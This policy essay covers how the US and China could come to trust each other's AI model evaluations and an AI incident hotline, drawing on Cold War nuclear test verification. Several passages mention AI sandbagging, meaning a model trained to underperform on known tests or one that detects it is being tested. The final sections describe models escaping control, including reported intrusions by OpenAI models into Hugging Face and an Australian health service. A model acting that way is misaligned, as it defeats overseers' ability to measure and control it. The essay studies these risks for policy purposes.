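| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 25.0 | 35.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 69.7 | 81.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 subjects) | 83.6 | 89.0 |

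US government testers gave the Chinese model higher marks on all three. National favouritism cannot easily explain that, though a suspicious reader might say each side had a reason to make China's model look either more dangerous or less dangerous.

The gap on Cybench could be due to chance, since a single run of 40 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. It could also be due to the Shanghai laboratory's limit of 30 messages, or 15 rounds of action and response, after which it counted a task as failed. The gap in science is about 23 of the 198 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance. The laboratory also gave R1-0528 exactly the same score, 69.7, as DeepSeek's V3-0324, which, unlike R1-0528, does not reason at length before answering. The matching scores may be a coincidence or may point to a fault in the set-up.

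Results for American models differ more. Concordia reported that the best Cybench score of any model was 40, while CAISI measured 73.5 for GPT-5. Concordia's monitoring included GPT-5, so if it ran Cybench on that model, the two results are at least 13 tasks apart. A Chinese official who relied on Concordia's number would seriously underestimate how well American models can hack.

The Shanghai laboratory can reach closed American models only through the companies' online services, where safeguards may block a hacking task. CAISI tested recent closed American models with those outer safeguards disabled, because their developers cooperated. Beijing is therefore more likely to underrate American models than Washington is to underrate Chinese ones.

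Testers agree when they work in the same way. To check that it had installed the models correctly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result for V4 on the science questions, and Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on the same questions and on a mathematics test. Even two friendly governments need such checks, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in its joint report with Britain two weeks later.

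### What would make a rival's result believable

The simplest remedy is for both sides to run the same model weights. CAISI already downloads Chinese models from a public website and runs them, and the Shanghai laboratory has run smaller American open models from Meta and Google. This has not happened with the best American models because their developers do not release the weights.

To check a test, a rival also needs the protocol, meaning the prompts, limits and marking rules. CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory both use Inspect, a free testing program from UK AISI. The Shanghai laboratory published the instructions it gave to the models and the number of attempts it allowed, and CAISI publishes its computing budgets and settings. But CAISI keeps some of its most informative tests private, with good reason. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or not, and then get high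 scores that mean little. As a result, nobody in Beijing can repeat the test on which DeepSeek V4 fell furthest short of its developer's claims. CAISI could partly address this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the questions before it tests a model, and the questions themselves once it retires them. Outsiders could then confirm that it had not changed the questions in the meantime.

Test results are more believable when they are unfavorable to the tester's own side. If an honest tester is five times as likely as a biased one to publish such a result, a reader who first thought both equally likely should become 83 percent confident that the tester is honest. For example, China's Concordia has praised Claude and GPT, and America's CAISI has reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

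A result showing that a model is dangerous is sometimes hard to interpret, because it also shows that the model is capable. When the Shanghai laboratory ranked DeepSeek's model first for hacking, it identified a Chinese product as a risk but also drew attention to its ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned in August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. The warning also advertised the model. The delay is better evidence of concern about safety than the warning, because Z.ai gave up two weeks in a market where rivals release models constantly.

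Joint testing has begun, but only among allies. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 together before its weights were public. Britain's involvement makes an American error less likely, but it will not do much for Chinese trust. Government institutes also compare methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, but the United States hosted its first meeting, in San Francisco, and China was not a founding member. Tests by a laboratory in a third country that both governments deal with would be more persuasive, and Neo Research in Singapore has shown that even a small private laboratory can find faults in both countries' models. There seems to be no public record of the American and Chinese governments testing a model together.

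They have not tried blind testing either, in which the tester does not know whose model it is. A neutral laboratory could take ten open models, secretly train five of them in a harmless but measurable skill, and send all ten, unnamed, to an American and a Chinese tester. Each would have to say which five had the skill before seeing the other's answer. Someone guessing would pick the right five only once in 252 tries on average, so success would be strong evidence of competence. Hiding a model's origin is difficult because its structure or style may reveal it, but the testers could still be kept from knowing which models had the extra training. The nearest official project is an American one, a NIST programme that will give researchers a sequestered environment for evaluations, but it does not test the testers. Scientists who measured nuclear explosions for rival governments also had to show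 that their instruments agreed.

### When the test is a secret

These remedies all involve showing the rival something, which a government may be very reluctant to do when the tests concern weapons. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to include questions about the steps that stop people from making one. An enemy would learn from the questions where the difficulties are, and from the marking scheme how to overcome them. CAISI's private biology test avoids part of the problem by measuring only whether a model answers and in how much detail. It does not check whether the answer is right, so it cannot show whether the model's help would work.

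Even a model's test score can be sensitive. If American officials tell Beijing that a model has passed a demanding weapons test, they reveal what the model can do and suggest that it is worth copying or stealing. If they withhold the score, a later warning about the model will look like a political claim.

Hacking tests are easier to share if they use flaws that software makers have already repaired. ExploitBench, for example, gives the model a vulnerable version of the software inside Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes it. A test using unrepaired flaws would measure real danger better, but sharing it would amount to giving away cyber weapons.

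One way round the dilemma is to run the test without showing the tester the model or the model's owner the questions. A Chinese tester could load encrypted questions onto a sealed machine holding an American model, and both sides would receive only the total score. According to NIST, CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without revealing them. The two governments would still have to agree on the machine, much as they would for checks on training. They also could not tell from a total score whether a question was badly written.

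### What rivals could share

The dangers of sharing research depend on the subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers four: joint work might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, leak secrets, or let the rival do deliberate harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software. The paper examines these dangers in four areas of research: verification methods, protocols and good practice, shared infrastructure, and evaluations.

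They find verification methods and protocols the most suitable for cooperation. A protocol can specify how many attempts to allow, when to switch off safeguards and who must be told about an alarming result, without including any dangerous questions. Evaluations are riskier because tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities draw on national security information. Shared infrastructure gives each side a way into the other's systems.

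Sharing test protocols carries some risk, because any good protocol includes elicitation, and a technique that draws out a model's full hacking ability for a test will also do so for an attacker. But the risk is modest for methods that are already public, and the comparison of R1-0528 suggests that ordinary details such as message limits would explain much of the disagreement between tests.

Sharing protocols would fit the exchange of pre-release testing practices that Bessent expected before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times reported that he linked the dialogue to a wish to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The United States could begin without declassifying anything, because NIST has already published practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a person attempting a task. The draft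 is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, so Chinese experts can already read it and reply.

Running the same open-weight model on the same public test would be a better first step for CAISI and a Chinese laboratory than exchanging documents, which would show only what each side claims to do. They would run the test first with their usual settings and then with identical ones. If the scores converged on the second run, each side would know how to adjust for the other's settings when comparing results. Engineers would need to look for a fault if the scores still differed. The exercise would require little money, reveal no secrets and work with a model from either country.

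Such work became more important after Shenzhen. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed "to do some joint guardrails" for AI. The two countries would need a common way to tell when a model has reached a joint guardrail. Beijing would have only the American test result for an unreleased American model, unless the company or the US government let an outsider repeat the test.

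## How rival scientists came to accept each other's nuclear measurements

The United States and the Soviet Union had similar trouble believing each other about nuclear explosions. They began discussing limits on nuclear tests in 1958, but any limit depended on measurements that either side might dispute. Their scientists took about thirty years to agree on how to measure each other's underground explosions, and agreed only after each country let the other's specialists bring instruments to its test site. American and Chinese weapons scientists began working together in the 1990s, but that exchange lasted only a few years.

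### The system agreed in Geneva

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that experts work out how to detect secret nuclear tests before diplomats negotiated a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first objected that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but he agreed in May. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Moscow saw the experts' meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while Washington wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

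The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Four Western countries sent scientists, as did the Soviet Union and three of its allies. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the sea, which give off sound, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground test produces only seismic waves, and so do earthquakes. The experts had data from just one such test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

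The scientists planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas after an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. The Americans wanted a clear first movement at five stations, and calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Both sides eventually accepted a British compromise of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, which would identify 90 percent of events at five kilotons.

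The Soviet delegates often gave way when Western scientists produced measurements. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville, an American intelligence official, recalls that the Soviets had used theory to calculate how far away a station could detect the sound of an explosion in the air. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges, which the Soviets accepted with minor changes. The Soviets also accepted foreign observers on sampling flights over their territory, and the principle that inspectors could visit suspicious sites. Many of the Americans had arrived expecting the Soviets to seek a system they could evade, but Scoville reports that all the Western representatives who discussed the question changed their minds.

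The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted one after every suspicious event the network could not identify, and there might be 20 to 100 of those a year. The Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

### One set of data, two national answers

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada. The following January, its negotiators told the Soviets that the tests had produced weaker signals than expected, so many more earthquakes would resemble explosions of a given size. The Geneva network would identify 90 percent of events only at about 20 kilotons. Moscow thought Washington was using data that only it had to reopen a finished agreement, and for months Soviet diplomats refused to consider the data.

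Seismologists from both sides finally examined the data in November and December 1959. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the meetings from the verbatim records. The Soviets complained that the American instruments did not match the 1958 specification, and the Americans replied that no existing instrument did, including Soviet ones. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko then wanted to exclude readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. His American counterpart, Carl Romney, insisted on using all the readings. Including the disputed ones lowered the average magnitude for the largest test from 5.1 to 4.8.

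Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of a seismic wave, so one more unit means a wave ten times as large. With *Y* for the yield in kilotons, the two delegations fitted different lines to the results:

- American: magnitude = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: magnitude = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The lines cross at about 45 kilotons, so the two sides nearly agreed about large explosions but disagreed about small ones, which would be the easiest to hide. At one kiloton, the American line gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet line 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, and the Soviets only 3,000.

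Every scientist took his own country's side, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to ban tests. Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, presented a theory that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. The Soviet delegation never accepted that this would work in practice. Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, and he thinks the Americans were genuinely worried about detection. The data were poor enough that honest people could interpret them the way their governments preferred.

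Later research supported the Soviets on some points and the Americans on others. Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, the true number was about zero. But the Americans were right to doubt the 1958 system, because background noise often hides the first movement of the ground. Comparing two kinds of wave works much better, since explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes do. Seismologists developed that method too late for the 1963 treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

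The Americans had also dismissed useful evidence from the Soviets. In March 1960 the Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported that it shook the ground as much as a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada would. Latter did not accept this because the Soviets had given no details he could use to check it. Seismologists now expect both explosions to register about magnitude 4.5, so the Soviet report was true.

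### A legal test that looked three times too large

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither had ratified it when the limit was due to take effect in 1976, but both said they would comply. Seismic stations all over the world could detect an explosion that large, but it was difficult to estimate its yield from outside the country.

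American seismologists had worked out the relation between magnitude and yield mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the site weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits them better. Richards and Zavales give the formulas that researchers later established for typical explosions at each site:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
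- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

Suppose a distant station records a magnitude of 6.1. With the Semipalatinsk formula, log *Y* is (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75, or 2.2, and the yield is about 160 kilotons. With the Nevada formula, log *Y* is about 2.69 and the yield is 490 kilotons. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for a Semipalatinsk test would report a large violation where there was at most a slight one.

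American analysts therefore had to subtract a correction from Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada formula. The next table applies different corrections to a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, which would have a magnitude of about 6.08.

| Correction to the magnitude | Apparent yield |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

The American government chose a magnitude correction of 0.2 in 1977. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argues that the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), an Air Force review panel had deliberately recommended a low value to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The low value made legal tests look like violations, and from 1981 the executive branch repeatedly accused Moscow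 of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact and cited them as a warning against signing arms agreements without ironclad verification.

Surface waves also gave seismologists evidence against the charge, because the rock under a test site hardly affects them. When Evernden and Marsh used these waves to estimate the yields of 33 Soviet tests, the results were a quarter to a third of those from the uncorrected Nevada formula. But even with a correction of 0.45, the largest tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh suspected that some further detail of the rock explained this figure, but a critic could still attribute it to cheating, and data gathered from outside the Soviet Union could not rule out either.

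People debating the issue in Washington also confused random error with error caused by a wrong formula. Officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some of that error is random, and combining estimates from three independent kinds of seismic wave would reduce a random factor of two to about 1.5. But extra measurements do not correct a wrong formula, so a hundred stations could all produce estimates very close to 467 kilotons and all be wrong.

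Pentagon witnesses also told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might actually have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have had less than a one-in-40 chance of appearing legal, and about the same chance of appearing larger than 600 kilotons. A government planning to cheat could not control whether the measurement came out too low or too high.

### Stations beside the test sites

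The 1974 treaty included a way to settle the formula. Once both countries had ratified the treaty, they would tell each other the yields of two past tests from each distinct area of their test sites. But the Senate delayed its approval, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests. That delayed the exchange of data that would have answered their doubts until June 1988.

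Export controls blocked another attempt. In 1979 American negotiators proposed placing an American seismic station at Obninsk in Russia, and the Soviets agreed a few months later. By then, the United States had restricted technology exports in response to the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it decided it could not supply the equipment.

A private group made more progress. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk site. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that researchers from three American universities had installed the first by 9 July. The plan also included three matching stations near the Nevada site, and in November NRDC described a computer network that would link all six with offices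 in Moscow and Washington.

The Soviet Union had suspended testing when the stations opened, so at first they had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. They could still help measure the effect of the rock, because waves from a distant earthquake pass through the rock under a station on their way up, much as waves from an explosion pass through it on their way out. Evernden and Marsh thought recordings of these earthquake waves would be the ideal way to find the correction, and hoped the American team would obtain them.

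The stations also showed that Moscow would now admit foreign instruments, which Western governments had sought since 1958. But in 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for twelve official stations in the Soviet Union, while a Pentagon official complained that seismologists had "no hard data" from there. In 1988, universities and the US Geological Survey began a larger programme with the Soviet Academy.

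### Two methods on one explosion

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the end nearest the explosion. They estimate the yield from how quickly the cable shortens, which shows how fast the shock wave is spreading. Officials claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit. The method also could not detect a secret test, because someone has to install the cable beforehand.

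Moscow preferred seismology. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported. Each would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, weapons scientists from both countries had joined the negotiations in Geneva that year to help the diplomats resolve the dispute.

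A statement from the Reagan Library (1988) announced the first explosion, in Nevada on 17 August, with a second to follow near Semipalatinsk in September. Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that the American cables measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. The Soviet news agency TASS reported an American "violation" found by the Americans' own method. The cable readings were only 11 to 16 percent above the Soviet estimate, well within the error that American officials had claimed for CORRTEX. This time Washington had to explain that a reading slightly above the limit does not prove a violation.

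One explosion of known size can greatly reduce the uncertainty in the formula relating magnitude to yield. Suppose a cable at Semipalatinsk measures a yield of 120 kilotons and distant stations record a magnitude of 6.01. The Nevada formula predicts 5.60 for that yield, so the correction is 0.41. Even if the cable measurement were off by a factor of 1.3, the correction would still lie between 0.31 and 0.50. This would show, without any theory of the Earth's interior, that the official figure of 0.2 is too low.

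Publication also let outsiders check the yields. The American government would not release the Soviet yields it had received, even with Soviet permission. But a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, and Norwegian instruments had recorded four of the recent tests. Their readings matched the published yields to within 30 percent. In February 1990 the White House dropped the word "likely" from its charge of Soviet violations and wrote only that past evidence "suggested" them. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

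Political change helped, as well as better measurement. Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute lasted so long because the agencies that judged whether the treaty was verifiable also wanted to continue testing. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral themselves, since Paine worked for NRDC and van der Vink for the university consortium that was installing stations in the Soviet Union. But they support their claim by quoting a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some colleagues regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues" because they would delay a complete ban. Better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev allowed the instruments to be brought to the test sites. After that, anyone who still wanted to accuse Moscow had to dispute measurements that Americans had helped to make.

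### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

The three main American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, arranged an exchange with their Chinese counterparts in 1994 and 1995. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) names the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology. The scientists began with arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Americans shared their methods of guarding and accounting for bomb material, and in 1998 the two sides demonstrated some of the equipment together in Beijing. They also worked on ways to monitor arms agreements.

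American specialists also visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including the Lop Nur test site, according to AFSA, the association of American diplomats. Their knowledge of the tunnels' geology and depth later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely. Misjudging the rock had earlier led to years of false accusations against the Soviet Union. By showing the Americans its tunnels, China made such a mistake less likely, but it also gave a rival better intelligence about its weapons.

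On 25 May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Beijing denied this and argued that ample information on American weapons was available from open sources, the Arms Control Association reported. The Cox Report also suggested that weapons scientists had met without proper controls during the exchange. Di Capua, who worked at Livermore and so was defending his own laboratory, replied that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning and that the programme was just starting to produce results.

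Wolfgang Panofsky, who had been on the American side in the 1959 talks, objected more broadly in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had counted the losses from scientific contact without weighing the benefits. He was right, but the benefits were hard to show, because nobody notices when better locks in a Chinese storeroom prevent a theft, while the alleged loss of a warhead design is front-page news.

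The exchange stopped, and it did not resume even after the espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, collapsed in 2000. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that the physicist Hui Zhang was still trying to persuade the two countries to resume it, starting with less sensitive work.

The Soviet and American scientists had met to settle a particular number, and each government could see what it would get in return for access. The laboratories' work with China was useful but less focused. When the accusations came, supporters of the exchange could not point to a dispute it had settled or a treaty that depended on it.

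### What this means for testing AI

The 1988 experiment supports having American and Chinese laboratories test the same AI model. A difference in their methods, such as a limit on messages, shifts every score in the same direction, much as a formula for the wrong type of rock skews estimates of a bomb's yield. Repeating the test does not remove this error. AI testing is easier in one respect, because testers can run the same weights many times but can explode a bomb only once.

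But the rock at Semipalatinsk stays the same, so once seismologists had the correct formula, they could apply it to tests from ten years earlier and to any that followed. A correction worked out on one AI model may be wrong for the next, which might need different prompts or detect that it is being tested. Testers would have to repeat the comparison as developers released new models. An unreleased model also produces no signal like the seismic waves from a 150-kiloton explosion, which instruments around the world can detect.

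Giving testers access to AI models is also more dangerous. A tester who copies a model's weights has the model itself, whereas a seismologist who studied Soviet rock took home only a formula and some knowledge of Soviet weapons. Joint testing of closed models is therefore more like the Chinese laboratory exchange than the Soviet experiment. The US government already accuses Chinese companies of stealing from American models, so an American official who gave Chinese testers access to one could expect accusations like those in the Cox Report.

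AI also has no agreed unit of danger. Two laboratories might agree that a model completes 32 percent of a hacking test and still disagree about whether that is alarming. The kiloton measures energy rather than danger, and the 150-kiloton limit was not based purely on science. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, then raised the figure because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. The American and Chinese governments could adopt an equally imperfect limit for AI if both could measure what it restricts.

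An AI test would be easier to cheat on, however. The nuclear equivalent of a model that hides its abilities was a bomb set off in an underground cavity to muffle the blast, which proved hard to arrange. In 1962 American researchers planned a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known test for much less money, and without any digging that satellites could detect.

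## Whether an incident channel would be used

Even careful testing will miss some dangerous models, and some models may escape during the tests. The direct line that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 is meant for such cases. Unlike joint testing, it doesn't require either government to show the other a model. But to use it, a government would have to decide quickly, with incomplete facts, to tell a rival that something had gone wrong at home.

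### From proposal to promise

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) appeared within a month of the Geneva talks. Bessent proposed an American version to He Lifeng's team in New York on 20 September 2026. Afterwards, Bessent told reporters it was a "notification mechanism" for incidents, or for a situation "that rises up to a national security level from AI" (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). He presented it as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese negotiators did not say whether they accepted, but within a week both governments had announced that there would be a channel.

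Bessent gave a slightly fuller account on 10 November. Either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). His September description instead covered any AI incident that threatened national security, whoever had built the model. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down American hospitals, the September description would cover the attack. Under the November one, Beijing might have to send the warning, although it would probably know less about the attack than Washington did.

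China has published no comparable description. Xinhua's report on Bessent's speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentioned the dialogue but not the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. "Promptly" could mean an hour or a week.

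The Shenzhen meeting two days later did not fill these gaps. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but Xinhua's account records no joint decision on AI. By early December neither government had announced that the line was open.

Whether an incident channel lasts could depend on its staffing. Asia Society points out that neither the 2024 Geneva dialogue nor the State Department post of one of the officials who led it survived the change of American president. In July 2026 Beijing still expected to need a month of internal consultation to choose which ministries would attend the new talks, according to Quartz (2026). If consultation takes that long, China will need to name its duty officers well before an emergency.

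### When a government would warn

A warning can stop the rival from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it can help the rival's engineers contain the damage before it spreads. But the sender exposes a weakness and invites blame, and the rival may not believe the warning.

In a hypothetical case, an American model escapes and breaks into a Chinese network. Warning Beijing would do Washington 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and what the warning reveals about the model. If Beijing takes the intrusion for a deliberate attack, its response would do Washington 10 units of harm. Let *d* be the chance that Beijing would discover the intrusion unaided and blame the American government, and *b* the chance that it would believe a warning. The expected harm is 10*d* from silence and 2 + 10(1 − *b*) from a warning, so Washington should warn if *d* is above 1.2 − *b*. That threshold is 30 percent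 if Beijing would believe nine warnings out of ten, and 70 percent if it would believe only half.

Washington therefore has most to gain from warning Beijing when an American model is active in Chinese networks, because Beijing would probably find it and suspect American intelligence agencies. It has more to gain from staying silent when the model has stayed inside American systems, or when the incident shows that an unreleased model can find flaws nobody else knows about, because Beijing would then learn from the warning what to look for.

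Beijing would want to warn about a Chinese model loose in American networks for the same reason. It might also gain by warning that criminals had modified a Chinese open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights and American defenders would need time to prepare. But Washington has already barred federal civilian agencies from using Chinese AI, and an admission of failure could justify wider bans. A detailed warning might also reveal which foreign data centre the developer had rented.

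Both governments would also worry that the other could launch a cyberattack and then use the channel to blame a runaway model. The government receiving a warning would be more likely to believe it if it included details that could be checked against that government's own network records, especially if the sender helped to stop the attack.

### Unanswered calls

Earlier lines of communication between the two countries have often failed in a crisis. A direct line between the presidents opened in 1998, but after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Bill Clinton's call for about a week. On 1 April 2001, a US Navy surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing at a Chinese base, where China held them for 11 days. For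 much of the first day after the collision, American diplomats could not get a senior Chinese official to take their calls.

The two defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up their own telephone link. They normally arrange calls in advance, so the link is better suited to planned conversations than to emergencies. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate change. China could suspend AI talks over chip controls just as easily.

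The balloon episode of 2023 is the closest parallel to an AI accident. On 4 February, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs. China refused and later said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere. Beijing had also waited until 3 February to say that the balloon was a civilian airship blown off course. By then, six days had passed since the balloon entered American airspace over Alaska and a day since the Pentagon had made it public, and few Americans believed the explanation. If it was true, an early warning might have prevented much of the crisis.

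Some calls have worked. On 30 October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Li took the call, and Milley told him no attack was coming.

Chinese leaders seem to take calls that bring information they want. They refuse when they want to show anger, and perhaps also when they have not yet agreed on what to say. A warning about an escaped American model would resemble Milley's call, so Beijing would probably accept it. It is much less certain that Beijing would send such a warning, since in all these cases it was the Americans who tried to call.

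Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the two militaries' talks on safety at sea, which began in 1998. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But these talks were among those China cancelled in 2022, and they did not resume until 2024. The record suggests that regular meetings can help maintain contact over decades, but a warning system also has to work while the two countries are in a dispute.

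### Moscow's teleprinter and Chernobyl's rules

The Moscow-Washington hotline avoided some of these problems. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the leaders took hours to arrive. The two governments set up the hotline the next year, using teleprinters to send text. Leaders had time to read a message and think, and neither side had to agree to a conversation before receiving one. Operators at both ends sent regular test messages, so they would soon notice a fault.

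The hotline helped to prevent a misunderstanding in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised to tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

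The rules on nuclear accidents are more detailed. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both China and the United States have joined. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The state concerned must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must name a contact point and answer reasonable requests for more information.

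These rules don't guarantee that governments will report accidents. They let governments decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, much as an AI channel might leave out military systems. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which researchers traced to the southern Urals, the site of Russia's Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The levels in Europe were too low to be dangerous, so a government could also have argued that it had no duty to report. The fallout gave other countries evidence of the release, but an escaped AI model may leave traces only in the records of the companies involved.

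An AI rule based on the nuclear one could require a warning when an operator has lost control of a system that has entered, or may enter, networks in the other country and could do serious harm there. Officials would still argue about what counts as "serious", but they would know what they had to decide.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before any incident channel existed. Neither the German Marshall Fund's description of the incident nor Delangue's account to the UN Security Council, as Roytburg reports it, suggests that anyone ordered the attack.

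No single party would have had all the facts at the start. Hugging Face's engineers could see an intruder in their systems, but they could not easily tell from network records alone whether it was a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or a runaway model. OpenAI had the records that could connect the intrusion to its own training, once somebody checked them. The US government depended on what the companies told it. Under California's 15-day reporting deadline, a company could obey the law and still leave the government with nothing to send through the channel for two weeks.

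An earlier OpenAI incident shows how long such news can take to reach another country. EconoTimes reports that in June, during an internal exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Australia's government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia is a close American ally and was the victim, so Beijing could hardly have counted on a faster warning.

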